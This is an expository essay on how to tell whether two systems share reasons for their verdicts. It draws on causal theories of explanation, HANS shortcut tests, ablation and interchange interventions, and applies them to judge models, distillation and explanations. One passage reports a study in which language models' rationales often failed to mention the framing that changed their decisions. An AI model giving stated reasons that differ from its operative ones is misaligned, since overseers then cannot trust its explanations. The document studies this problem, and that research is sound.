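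A relationship may hold under some interventions and not others. A spring pulls back with a force proportional to how far someone stretches it, until they stretch it too far and it breaks. Woodward calls a relationship invariant under the changes under which it still holds. Similarly, a reviewer might accept ads of 20 to 100 characters and reject those of 101 to 500, but also reject an "ad" that consists of a single letter. This reviewer would be rejecting long ads for their length, even though making an ad shorter would not always help.

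One criticism, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the theory seems to imply that more detail always makes an explanation better. A complete description of what goes on in the reviewer's brain would answer many more "what if" questions than the rule "reject if over 100 characters", so it would seem to be the better explanation. But an advertiser has no use for most of those answers. The criticism does show that one can ask several sets of questions. The reviewer who counts characters and the one who deletes the first 100 would give the same verdict however the ad was changed, so telling them apart requires questions about changes to the intermediate steps, such as what would happen if the first reviewer lost count.

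### When either fault would be enough

Woodward's 1997 account covers general patterns, such as how a reviewer's verdicts vary with length. He sets aside explanations of particular events, partly because such events can be overdetermined, meaning that two or more features are each sufficient for the outcome, so removing only one changes nothing. Individual verdicts are often overdetermined, because a bad ad can have more than one thing wrong with it.

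Suppose a reviewer has rejected an ad that is too long and has hashtags. An editor can shorten the ad by cutting ordinary words, replace the hashtags with ordinary words of the same length, or do both. The table below lists five rules the reviewer might be using and, for each rule, whether each edit would change the verdict to "accept".

| Reviewer's rule | Shorten | Remove hashtags | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|
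| Reject for length only | yes | no | yes |
| Reject for hashtags only | no | yes | yes |
| Either fault suffices | no | no | yes |
| Both faults needed | yes | yes | yes |
| Reject everything | no | no | no |

Suppose the editor tries only the first two edits, one at a time. Three of the rules give distinct results: "yes, no" for length only, "no, yes" for hashtags only, and "yes, yes" if the reviewer needs both faults to reject the ad. But "no, no" could mean either that each fault is enough for rejection, so both matter, or that the reviewer rejects everything, so neither does. A reviewer who rejects ads with either fault would still reject this one after a single edit, because one fault remains, and would accept it only after both edits.

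The double edit alone can't identify the rule, because it changes the verdict under four of the five rules. All three edits together can, provided the rule is one of the five. Three yes-or-no results can form eight patterns. Five of these match the five rules, and the other three belong to odd rules under which removing a fault can turn an acceptance into a rejection. The number of combinations grows quickly with more faults. If an ad had ten faults, each sufficient for rejection, it would stay rejected after 1,022 of the 1,023 possible ways to remove one or more of them.

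The same puzzle is familiar in law. Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) calls this perhaps the most widely used test of causation in cases about liability for harm. Suppose an arsonist drops a match in a forest just as lightning strikes, and either alone would have started the fire. On the but-for test, neither was a cause, because the forest would still have burned if one of them had been absent. The arsonist could therefore argue that the match did not cause the fire.

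Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, offer a remedy. They describe a situation by a set of equations, each of which gives the value of one variable in terms of others. For a reviewer who rejects an ad with either fault, the equation is

R = L or H

where L is 1 if the ad is too long, H is 1 if it has hashtags, and R is 1 if the reviewer rejects it. The ad in question has L = 1 and H = 1, so R = 1. Setting L to 0 leaves R at 1, because H is still 1. But Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl also allow tests of dependence under a contingency, in which some other variable has a value that it did not actually have. If H is 0, then R is 1 when L is 1 and 0 when L is 0. The verdict depends on length under that contingency, so length was a cause of the rejection. By the same reasoning, so were the hashtags.

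For a reviewer who rejects everything, the equation is R = 1. No contingency makes the verdict depend on length or hashtags, so neither was a cause. The single edits missed this difference between the reviewer who rejects everything and the one who objects to either fault. To test whether length was a cause, an editor can remove the hashtags and compare two versions of the ad, one still too long and one shortened. The reviewer who objects to either fault rejects only the long version, while the reviewer who rejects everything rejects both.

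If removing a single fault changes the verdict, no contingency is needed. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) notes that on Halpern and Pearl's definition such dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. *Actual Causation in CP-logic* (2011) describes two arsonists whose matches correspond to the third and fourth rules in the table. Each arsonist passes the but-for test if the forest burns only when both drop a match, but neither passes if one match is enough, although both are causes.

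Halpern and Pearl also require that a cause contain nothing superfluous. Without this requirement, if dropping a match causes a fire, the combination of dropping a match and sneezing would also count as a cause. Similarly, a reviewer could cite an ad's length together with its blue border as the cause of a rejection, even if the border never mattered.

### Causes of the verdict and ways to change it

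An advertiser who knows only that both faults caused the rejection still doesn't know what to do. Adding the foil, the alternative verdict, to the same equations can show this. An answer to "why did the reviewer reject the ad rather than accept it?" then gives two sets of values for the same features: the actual values, which caused the rejection, and other values, which would have led to acceptance. A feature whose value differs between the two sets is a difference-maker. Ana rejected the ad rather than returning it because it was late instead of on time, and she rejected it rather than approving it because it was too long instead of within the limit.

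Under the rule that either fault is enough for rejection, neither the ad's length nor its hashtags are a difference-maker alone. Together they are, because both would have had to change for the ad to be accepted. Under the rule that rejection requires both faults, each is a difference-maker on its own, because changing either one would have been enough for the ad to be accepted.

Explaining the rejection and avoiding it can therefore require different amounts of information. If either fault alone is enough for a rejection, a reviewer who cites only the length has named a sufficient one, but an advertiser who fixes only the length will be rejected again. If the reviewer rejects only ads with both faults, the advertiser can fix whichever is easier, but neither fault explains the rejection by itself. The second part of *Causes and Explanations* makes a similar point about arsonists. If it took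 two of them to burn the forest, naming one would only prompt a search for the other.

The equations can also explain why the reviewer rejected one ad but accepted another. The same rule applies to both, so the explanation is the features the rule uses that differ between the two ads. This is Lipton's comparison again, with the advantage that the equation specifies which features correspond.

Even with the right equations, people may disagree about which cause to call *the* reason. Lipton observes that the oxygen and the spark both cause a fire, but we normally cite only the spark. According to *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models*, Halpern and Pearl recognised that a causal model alone doesn't settle every question about what caused what, and later work added assumptions about what is normal or typical. Suppose that a reviewer rejects only ads that are too long and also have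 hashtags, and that nearly every ad in the trade has hashtags. Most people would say that the reviewer rejected an ad for its length. In a trade where nearly all ads were too long but few had hashtags, they would say that the reviewer rejected the same ad for its hashtags. The reviewer's rule is the same in both trades, so two observers could name different reasons while agreeing completely about how the reviewer works.

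### When one cause gets there first

A definition of causation that allows any contingency can also count too many events as causes. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If Suzy had not thrown, whether the bottle shattered would have depended on Billy's throw, but his throw didn't break it. Halpern and Pearl therefore restrict which contingencies count, and *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) describes getting those restrictions right as a large part of the difficulty in defining causation.

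Halpern and Pearl give the example of a house in the path of two fires. Fire A reaches it first and burns it down, but fire B would have done the same a little later. To show that A was the cause, they consider the contingency that firefighters arrive after A but before B. In that case, the house would have survived if nobody had started fire A.

A reviewer can work in the same way. Suppose one reviewer checks the length first, rejects the ad if it is too long, and looks for hashtags only if it isn't. A colleague always checks for both faults before deciding. Each would reject an ad for either fault alone, so both reviewers belong in the third row of the table.

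When an ad has both faults, the first reviewer rejects it for its length and never looks for hashtags. If the reviewer had to decide right after the length check, the verdict would depend on length alone, just as the fate of the house depends on fire A if the firefighters come in time. The verdict would depend on hashtags only if the ad were short enough for the reviewer to go on and look for them, which this ad is not. The colleague notices both faults, and both cause the colleague's verdict.

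The equation R = L or H is correct for both reviewers, but it leaves out the order in which they check. Halpern and Pearl judge every causal claim relative to a particular model, and a model would need another variable, for whether the reviewer looked for hashtags, to distinguish these two. They give the same verdict on every ad, so a manager could find the variable's value only by watching them read.

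## What would it take to preserve a system's reasons?

A developer who distils a large model into a small one, replaces human graders with a judge model, or displays an explanation next to an answer may want to preserve only the original's verdicts. They may also want to preserve the reasons stated for those verdicts, the features that led to them, or the steps in between. A copy can keep some of these and lose others.

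### Four ways to match

Suppose two systems receive the same set of inputs. Four relations can hold between them:

- Verdict match: they give the same verdict on every input in the set.
- Stated-reason match: they cite the same considerations for their verdicts on every input.
- Operative-reason match: they give the same verdicts, and those verdicts change in the same way when someone changes the same features of the input.
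- Mechanism match: they reach their verdicts through intermediate steps that play the same causal roles, so that changing corresponding steps has the same effect on both.

Operative-reason match has to include verdict match, because two reviewers can change their verdicts in response to the same edits and still never agree. The length reviewer rejects every ad of more than 100 characters and accepts the rest. A contrary reviewer who did the opposite would disagree with the length reviewer on every ad, even though any edit that changed one's verdict would also change the other's.

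"Playing the same causal role" needs a more exact meaning. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define when a simple causal model correctly describes a complicated system such as a neural network. They use two translations. One, τ, turns states of the network into states of the simple model, and the other, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the model. The description is exact if, for every intervention i that has a translation,

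τ(network after i) = model after ω(i)

Intervening on the network, letting it run and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention first and carrying it out in the simple model. Two systems have a mechanism match if the same simple model describes both in this way. The model needs at least one variable between the input and the verdict, because otherwise it would only describe which inputs get which verdicts.

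Of the twelve possible implications between these relations, three hold. Mechanism match implies operative-reason match, because changing an input feature is one of the interventions under which both systems must behave like the model. This guarantee covers only the features included in the model. Operative-reason match implies verdict match by definition, so mechanism match does too. Four pairs of reviewers are enough to provide counterexamples to the other nine.

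| The two reviewers have | They lack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict match | Operative-reason match, mechanism match | One goes by length and the other by hashtags, and every ad has both faults or neither |
| Operative-reason match | Mechanism match | One counts the characters, and the other deletes the first 100 and checks whether anything is left |
| Verdict, operative-reason and mechanism match | Stated-reason match | Both count the characters, but one writes "too long" and the other "unsuitable" |
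| Stated-reason match | Verdict, operative-reason and mechanism match | Both always cite length, but one sets the limit at 100 characters and the other at 120, and some ads have 110 |

Even verdict match and stated-reason match together don't guarantee operative-reason match, as the hashtag reviewer who always writes "too long" showed.

Language models also cite reasons that differ from those behind their decisions. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) compares what models mention in their rationales with what changes their decisions. Changing how a report was framed reversed between half and four-fifths of the selected decisions, but only 20–68% of rationales acknowledged the framing. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged an increased probability in 92–97% of its rationales, although the increase changed its decision in only 30% of cases. The probability may have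 been acknowledged more often partly because a changed number is easier to name than changed wording.

Networks can match a causal model in operative reasons but not in mechanism. Khanzadeh and colleagues built three such networks with an idle pointer unit. When the tests covered larger image edits and direct changes to that unit, 97% of runs ended with causal models that made wrong predictions.

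### Scoring operative-reason match

Real systems rarely match completely, so it would help to know how close they come. The theories of explanation suggest a way to measure this. It is a working definition built from those theories, not an established metric:

1. Choose the variables, meaning the features of the input that might matter and the values they can take.
2. Choose the foils, the alternative verdicts of interest.
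3. Choose a set of interventions on the variables, including combinations.
4. For each input on which the two systems agree, list the interventions that would turn each system's verdict into the foil.
5. Divide the number of interventions on both lists by the number on at least one of them.

If F_A and F_B are the two lists, then

overlap = |F_A ∩ F_B| / |F_A ∪ F_B|

The score is 1 if exactly the same interventions flip both verdicts, and 0 if no intervention flips both. The foils come from Lipton, and the rule that an edit must change nothing else comes from Woodward. The combinations come from Halpern and Pearl, whose contingencies can reveal a cause that does not show up when only one thing is changed.

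An example from *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) shows why the combinations are needed. Miller extends Halpern and Pearl's equations to questions that compare two systems, including why two different models gave the same output. In the example, the first model sets R to the larger of P and Q, and the second sets R equal to P. If P is 1 and Q is 0, R is 1 in both. Changing P alone flips R in both models and changing Q alone flips it in neither, so the overlap is 1 if only single changes are counted. Changing both flips R only in the second model, so counting that combination lowers the overlap to 1/2.

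The three edits from the table of five rules can be applied to the ad that is too long and has hashtags: shorten it, remove the hashtags, or do both. The length reviewer would accept the ad after either edit that shortens it. The table below compares the length rule with each of the others. Its last two columns use a simpler score, the share of edits that have the same effect on both verdicts, including edits that flip neither.

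| Rule compared with length only | Edits that flip its verdict | Overlap | Same effect (3 edits) | Same effect (with 97 irrelevant edits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashtags only | remove hashtags, do both | 1/3 | 1/3 | 98/100 |
| Either fault suffices | do both | 1/2 | 2/3 | 99/100 |
| Both faults needed | all three | 2/3 | 2/3 | 99/100 |
| Reject everything | none | 0 | 1/3 | 98/100 |

The simpler score is easy to inflate. Suppose a tester adds 97 edits that none of these reviewers cares about, such as changes to the colour of the border. The length and hashtag reviewers then react alike to 98 edits out of 100, although they still share only one flip out of three. The length reviewer and someone who rejects everything also react alike to 98 edits. The overlap score ignores edits that flip neither verdict, but it still falls if only one reviewer cares about the border, because that flip appears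 on only one list.

Khanzadeh and colleagues measure the share of interventions on which two models give different answers, which is one minus the simpler score. This suits their purpose of certifying complete agreement, because the share is zero exactly when the two lists of answers are identical. The two measures differ only for partial matches.

If no edit flips either reviewer's verdict, both lists are empty and their overlap is undefined. Perhaps both reviewers reject everything, or perhaps the tester chose edits that don't change anything the reviewers base their verdicts on. Testers should report such inputs separately instead of counting them as perfect matches.

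The score also depends on which ad is edited. On an ad with neither fault, the edits would add faults, and the results for two of the rules swap, with the length rule scoring 2/3 against "either fault suffices" and 1/2 against "both faults needed". Over equal numbers of faulty and clean ads, both comparisons average 7/12, so an average alone can hide a real difference.

With more than two verdicts, each foil, or alternative verdict, needs its own score. Ana and Ben both rejected an overlong ad that arrived late from an agency that had broken the limit before. An editor could shorten the ad, make it punctual, clear the agency's record, or combine these, which gives seven possible edits. Each reviewer would approve the ad after any of the four edits that include shortening, and only those, so the overlap for "approve" is 1. If the ad stayed overlong, Ana would return it if it were punctual,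 and Ben would return it if the agency had a clean record. Three edits would lead at least one of them to return it, but only one would lead both to, so the overlap for "return" is 1/3. A single score that counted any change of verdict would be 5/7, which would obscure this disagreement.

Counting flips can be a crude measure when a system outputs probabilities. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, point out that an edit that raises a label's probability from 49% to 51% counts as a flip, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% does not. For systems that output probabilities, a tester should also compare how much each edit changes the two systems' probabilities.

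Distillation research has a close precedent for comparing systems around inputs on which they agree. In *Faithful Knowledge Distillation*, Lamb, Brunel and colleagues (2023) search for inputs where teacher and student agree but a small change makes them disagree. In one example, both networks recognise a handwritten 3 with similar confidence, but after a slight change to the pixels the student classifies it as an 8. Lamb and colleagues call a student faithful around an input if its confidence stays within a set distance of the teacher's for every change up to a fixed size. This test measures the worst case instead of a proportion, and it changes pixels, which nobody would cite as reasons for a classification.

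### Objections to the definition

When there are only two verdicts, two systems that match under every change to the input compute the same function, so it may seem unnecessary to mention reasons at all. If two reviewers agree on an ad and the same edits flip both verdicts, they also agree on every edited version. A perfect score therefore means that their verdicts match on a larger set of ads, or on all ads if the edits can turn any ad into any other.

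But nobody can test every input, and the definition helps a tester choose which ones to try. Shortening one ad that has both faults would reveal a difference between the length and hashtag reviewers that 10,000 unedited ads might not. Measuring accuracy can't replace such tests. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) reports that models with similar predictive performance can differ substantially in how far an input's internal representation must move before the prediction changes. Altering only the final stage of a classifier changed this distance while performance stayed largely the same. The objection does show that operative-reason match can't capture everything about how a system works, which is why mechanism match is a separate relation.

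In distillation, a small student can share the mechanism of a teacher with many times as many parts, because mechanism match only requires that one simple model describe both. Their parts don't have to correspond one to one. The reviewer who counts characters and the one who deletes the first 100 both work out whether the ad is over the limit, then reject it if so. Changing the first reviewer's count from 130 to 90 would lead that reviewer to accept the ad, and removing the text left after the second reviewer's deletion would lead the second to accept it too.

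In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) looked for shared mechanisms in language models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. The models completed sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Sun and Toneva compared the models' internal representations and scored each pair near 1 if the two models appeared to share a method and near 0 if they didn't. Pairs within the Pythia family averaged 0.73 and pairs within the GPT-2 family averaged 0.92, while pairs from different families averaged 0.13. On this task, a model can share more with one many times its size than with one of similar size from another family. The result shows that models of different sizes can match, but it doesn't show that distillation produces a match, because none of these models was distilled from another.

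The reply depends on which variables someone chooses to compare. The two reviewers match if the shared variable is whether the ad is over the limit, but not if it is the number of characters, because ads of 60 and 80 characters both leave the second reviewer with nothing. Sun and Toneva faced the same problem with 600 small networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. All were at least 96% accurate, but they used six different algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Pairs of networks with different sorting algorithms had an average score of 0.43, compared with 0.01 for pairs of one sorting and one counting network. Whether two sorting networks share a mechanism depends on how finely one distinguishes methods.

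Operative reasons can also be more or less specific. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. It would be misleading to say that the bird pecked because the target was crimson, since it would also have pecked at scarlet. Suppose a second bird pecks only at crimson. If the only intervention is to replace the target with a green one, both birds stop pecking and the overlap is 1. If the tester also tries scarlet, only the first bird pecks and the overlap falls to 1/2.

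Mechanism match becomes an empty relation if the translation between network and algorithm can be chosen too freely. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if translations can be arbitrarily complicated. They also found translations under which untrained language models with random weights perfectly matched an algorithm for the task with John and Mary.

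Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only linear translations, such as rotations. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network that had learned to tell whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the results. Groups of neurons didn't correspond to these steps, but the steps appeared after the space of neuron values was rotated. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that whether a system implements a computation depends on which translations are allowed, and they think the purpose of the explanation should guide that choice. Allowing only linear translations is convenient, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks store some information in non-linear ways, which a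 linear translation would miss.

A match always depends on the choice of variables, interventions and translations. A tester should choose these before seeing the results and name them when reporting a match. The tester can often base the choice on what the comparison is for. An advertiser, for instance, needs to know about features they can change.

Finally, preserving a bad reason may seem to be of little value. Suppose the client's brief limits length and allows hashtags, but the reviewer rejects ads for having hashtags. A newcomer who learns this rule perfectly has an overlap of 1 with the reviewer, and both reject ads for an irrelevant reason. A newcomer who wrongly concluded that the reviewer goes by length would have an overlap of only 1/3 on ads that are too long and contain hashtags, but would do the job better because they would be following the brief.

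Preservation and correctness therefore need separate tests. Both can use the same score, but the correctness test compares the system with the rule in the brief instead of with a second system. Lamb and colleagues reduce the problem by starting from a teacher that already withstands small changes to its inputs, so the student has something worth copying. An explanation, however, needs to preserve even bad reasons. If a reviewer rejects an ad for hashtags that the brief allows, the advertiser can object only if the explanation mentions the hashtags.

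### Which match each setting needs

In oversight, verdict match on a fair sample is enough if a judge model only has to estimate how people would label more of the same material. But developers also use judges' scores to train other models, and training favours whatever earns a high score, so features that used to occur together may stop doing so. A judge used this way needs an operative-reason match with the people it replaces, at least for features that training could alter. An overseer who wants a model to refuse requests because they are harmful needs the same kind of match between the model and the intended rule. If the overseer can't construct the inputs on which the model and the rule would differ, edits won't reveal the difference, and comparing mechanisms may be the only option left.

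How closely a distilled student must match its teacher depends on what the developer wants to infer from the teacher. A student that labels routine material may need only verdict match. A developer who relies on the teacher's safety tests needs operative-reason match, both on the kinds of input those tests covered and on the kinds the student will receive in use. A developer who wants to transfer knowledge of the teacher's internal workings, or a monitor that reads its internal states, needs mechanism match. Sun and Toneva suggest using mechanism match in the other direction, by studying a small model to understand a large one. Stated-reason match can't replace any of these three kinds of match.

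An explanation needs an operative-reason match with the model it explains, but only for the case and the foil in question. We can test for this match by treating the explanation as a rule. For example, "too long" implies that a shorter version would pass. An explanation that lists every feature of the input fails this test, because most of the changes in verdict it predicts won't occur. Siegel and colleagues show that an earlier test of explanations lacked this safeguard, so a model could get a perfect score by repeating the entire input. If an explanation is also presented as the steps by which the model reached its answer, as a chain of thought appears to be, it needs a mechanism match as well.

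## How can shared reasons be tested?

A tester can learn a lot about the reasons that produce a system's verdicts just by submitting inputs and reading the verdicts. Comparing the steps that lead to those verdicts usually requires access to the system's internal states. Most people who use a commercial language model see only its outputs, so this section starts with methods that don't require internal access.

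### Random samples and chosen edits

The length rule and the hashtag rule disagreed on 4% of the ads in the first batch. Suppose a manager wants to know whether two reviewers share a rule, and gives both of them 50 random ads of the same sort. If one goes by length and the other by hashtags, the probability that they agree on all 50 is

0.96^50 ≈ 0.13

A 95% chance of at least one disagreement takes 74 ads, the smallest n for which 0.96^n is 0.05 or less. If two rules disagree on a share *d* of cases, the number needed is about 3/*d*, which is 299 ads when *d* is 1% and 2,995 when it is 0.1%.

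One well-chosen edit also shows that the reviewers have different reasons. If the manager shortens an ad that is too long and has hashtags, but leaves the hashtags in, only the reviewer who objects to length will accept it.

The manager has to suspect that length matters before choosing that edit. If one reviewer went by hashtags and the other by exclamation marks, shortening ads would not reveal the difference, but a random sample might turn up a disagreement. It makes sense to use random cases to find unexpected disagreements and edits to find out what caused them.

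### Contrast sets

In linguistics, a minimal pair is two sentences that differ in a single respect. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) extends the idea to larger groups. A contrast set is a sample of inputs close to an original input, together with their correct labels. A model is consistent on the set only if it labels every member correctly.

Models with the same accuracy can differ in consistency, the share of minimal pairs in which a model gets both halves right. Suppose two models each make 50 errors on the 200 items in 100 minimal pairs, so both are 75% accurate. The first model's errors fall in 50 different pairs, so its consistency is 50%. The second model's errors fall in only 25 pairs, two in each, so its consistency is 75%. The first model often fails to respond to the difference that should change the label.

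Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change, for example when an edit to the questions makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) made symbolic edits to logic questions and found that accuracy mostly stayed stable, while individual answers changed more than the accuracy figures suggested.

Contrast consistency compares a model with the correct labels, whereas the overlap score compares two systems with each other and needs no labels.

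### HANS and the models that came after it

The best-known test of this kind concerns natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), meaning that the second must be true if the first is. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI, a large collection of labelled sentence pairs, relied on three rules of thumb.

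| Rule of thumb | What the rule assumes | A pair on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence made up of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete clause or phrase within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

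The training data favored these rules. In MNLI, the overlap rule gave the right answer for 2,158 pairs and the wrong answer for 261. In 133 of the pairs it got wrong, only the premise contained a negation, so a model could have gotten them right by adding another rule of thumb about the word "not".

The researchers wrote templates to generate 30,000 new pairs, called HANS. The rules of thumb give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. The researchers tested four models, including BERT, then one of the best language models, which was 84.1% accurate on ordinary MNLI pairs. All four were nearly always right when the premise entailed the hypothesis. When it didn't, their accuracy was mostly below 10%. Models that simply couldn't handle the new sentences would have scored near 50%, the same as guessing, so the much lower scores suggest that these models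 were applying something like the rules of thumb.

People found HANS fairly hard too. Online workers averaged 76% and three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so the rules of thumb probably didn't cause their mistakes.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the training data, and most of the models did very well on the test. This doesn't show that they had learned to follow the grammar. When the added pairs left out passive sentences that do entail the hypothesis, BERT got every such sentence wrong. It had still seen many passive sentences that don't entail the hypothesis, and had probably learned to answer "not entailed" whenever the premise was passive. Passing a test is much weaker evidence of a model's reasons once developers have trained the model on examples built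 like the test's.

BERT still fails HANS if it has only ordinary training. *UNMASK* (2026) reports 84.6% accuracy on MNLI but 9.5% on the HANS overlap pairs without entailment. Its method, which searches for shortcuts and then trains the model to rely on them less, raised the 9.5% to 54.3%, though results varied widely across three training runs. Size alone didn't remove the problem. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) reports that GPT-3 and the much smaller RoBERTa did about equally well on HANS after the same training on MNLI.

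*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that accuracy on pairs from HANS varied widely among chat models with no special training for the task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for pairs with entailment and then for pairs without it.

| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7 / 100.0 | 95.8 / 73.5 | 96.7 / 80.0 |
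| Gemini-Pro | 81.3 / 97.7 | 88.6 / 48.6 | 77.9 / 47.2 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 99.0 / 42.2 | 99.7 / 6.0 | 95.9 / 0.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.9 / 96.2 | 57.9 / 73.9 | 48.8 / 75.9 |

LLaMA2-Chat-13B's results look much like BERT's. GPT-4 largely did not rely on the rules of thumb, and Mistral-7B tended to make the opposite error, missing many real entailments. The prompt also affected the results. When Yuan and colleagues simply asked the question, LLaMA2-Chat-70B got 40.7% of the overlap pairs without entailment right. It got 3.6% right when the prompt included three solved examples, and 69.7% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. A model may therefore have different operative reasons under different prompts, so a tester who compares two models needs to keep the prompt fixed.

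A perfect score on a test where every item has the same correct answer is weak evidence of shared reasons. *Mind meets machine* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 100% on HANS, but every sentence pair in that test lacked entailment. A program that always answered "not entailed" would also have scored 100%, as the paper more or less acknowledges.

Some newer contrast sets no longer expose errors in the strongest models. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tests whether models can tell misogynistic abuse from text that quotes or condemns it, in a mixture of Hindi and English. A frontier model labelled all 416 items correctly. The study does not conclude that such models have solved the problem, and treats the result partly as an independent check on its own labels. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger reasoning model, gave very stable answers to simpler deduction puzzles,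 but edits to harder questions from a law school admission test still changed some of its answers.

So the shortcuts that HANS tests for are mostly a weakness of older and smaller models. There is still reason to build such tests, because BERT's score of 84.1% on ordinary pairs didn't show which rule it was using, and a higher score from a newer model wouldn't either.

### Edits that change too much

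An edit tests a reason only if it changes the intended feature and nothing else. Yuan and colleagues added obvious truths such as "and green is not red" to the end of hypotheses. These additions don't change the right answer, but GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. Yuan and colleagues take this as evidence that models rely on negation words.

Besides adding a negation, the edit reduces the share of the hypothesis's words that appear in the premise. McCoy and colleagues mention earlier researchers who added "and true is true" to hypotheses for that purpose. The edited text is also odd, which may be enough to lower accuracy. GPT-4's accuracy fell to 67.4% with additions like "and red is red", repeated five times, and to 70.0% with premises in the style of the Bible. These edits differ in length and position, so subtracting one drop from another wouldn't isolate the effect of negation.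 A better control would add "and red is red" once, in the same place as the negated phrase.

McCoy and colleagues took more care over this. They chose nouns that could plausibly be the subject or object of every verb, since a model could otherwise reject "The book read the student" for being absurd. They also used only verbs that appeared in the training data at least 50 times in each grammatical pattern the test needed.

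A tester can also remove everything the rule doesn't mention. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, trained image networks to tell drawings of foxes, which had triangular heads, from drawings of cats, which had round ones. They then removed the rectangles from the drawings, leaving only triangles and circles. Networks trained on 50 drawings averaged 59% on these bare shapes, barely above chance, and networks trained on 1,000 averaged 85%. Low scores may mean that the networks had learned something other than the shape of the head, but a network that did use the shape might also fail because it had never seen a head without a body. High scores are easier to interpret, since the networks had little except the shape to use.

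### Removing a part

A tester with access to a network's internal states can intervene on the steps between input and verdict. The simplest intervention is ablation, which replaces the output of one part with zeros, its average value, or its value on an unrelated input. If the verdict changes, the part presumably helped to cause the original verdict.

If removing a part doesn't change the verdict, that part may still have been a cause. The reviewer who checks length before hashtags would fail an ad with both faults because of its length. Without a character counter, the reviewer would still fail the ad, but because of its hashtags.

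Language models do something similar. They process text in a series of layers, each of which adds its output to a running total. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played (baseball). When they replaced the output of one attention layer, which moves information between words, later layers changed their output in ways that compensated. In the middle of the network, where the effect was strongest, these changes recovered about 70% of the loss in the answer's score.

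Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behaviour in several families of models when they removed a single attention head, a small component of such a layer. To illustrate how to measure it, they suppose that a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. Later parts of the model must then have made up the other 0.3. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a great deal from word to word. Sometimes it overshot, and the model did better without the head.

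Not all of this repair comes from backup components. Networks rescale their running total before producing an output, and Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to this rescaling. Setting a head's output to zero can disturb the scale so much that the right answer scores higher, even though the head had been supporting it. Substituting values from another input is usually safer, although these values need averaging over many inputs because each one adds noise.

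One remedy is to hold the later parts at their pre-ablation values and measure the removed part's direct contribution. Holding them fixed is a contingency in Halpern and Pearl's sense, like removing the hashtags before testing whether length matters. This direct measure misses the part's effects through later parts, so McGrath and colleagues compare it with the total effect, which they measure while letting the rest of the network respond.

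In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer just added, even without an ablation. The layer also adjusts the strength of this correction to the previous layer's contribution. So when one layer is ablated and the next seems to act as a backup, the next layer may sometimes just be making a smaller correction because there is less to correct.

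An ablation can therefore exaggerate the difference between two networks. Both may use the same part for the same purpose, but only one may have a backup. Removing the part would then change only the verdict of the network without a backup.

### Swapping a part

Ablation can show that a part matters, but not what information it carries. An interchange intervention is more specific. *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2021), which also uses the method to train small models, defines it with two inputs, a source and a base. The tester runs the network on the source and records the values of a group of neurons, then runs the network on the base, but sets those neurons to the recorded values and lets the rest of the network continue from there.

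A network like the one above could judge whether two pairs of letters show the same relation. It might use the obvious algorithm, which checks each pair and then compares the results, or one that stores the first letter and does all the comparing at the end. Both algorithms give the same answer to every input, so editing the letters can't show which one the network uses.

If the base is AA/BC and the source is AD/FF, the correct answer to both is "no", because each has one matching pair and one mismatched pair.

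| What the network runs on | Left pair matches? | Right pair matches? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, AA/BC | yes | no | no |
| Source, AD/FF | no | yes | no |
| Base, with the source's result for the left pair | no | no | yes |
| Base, with the source's first letter | yes | no | no |

If the neurons carry the result for the left pair, the swap should change the answer to "yes", which is not the answer to either input on its own. If they carry the first letter, the swap replaces an A with an A and nothing should change. The tester repeats this with many pairs of inputs and measures how often the network's answer matches the algorithm's prediction. Researchers call this proportion the interchange intervention accuracy.

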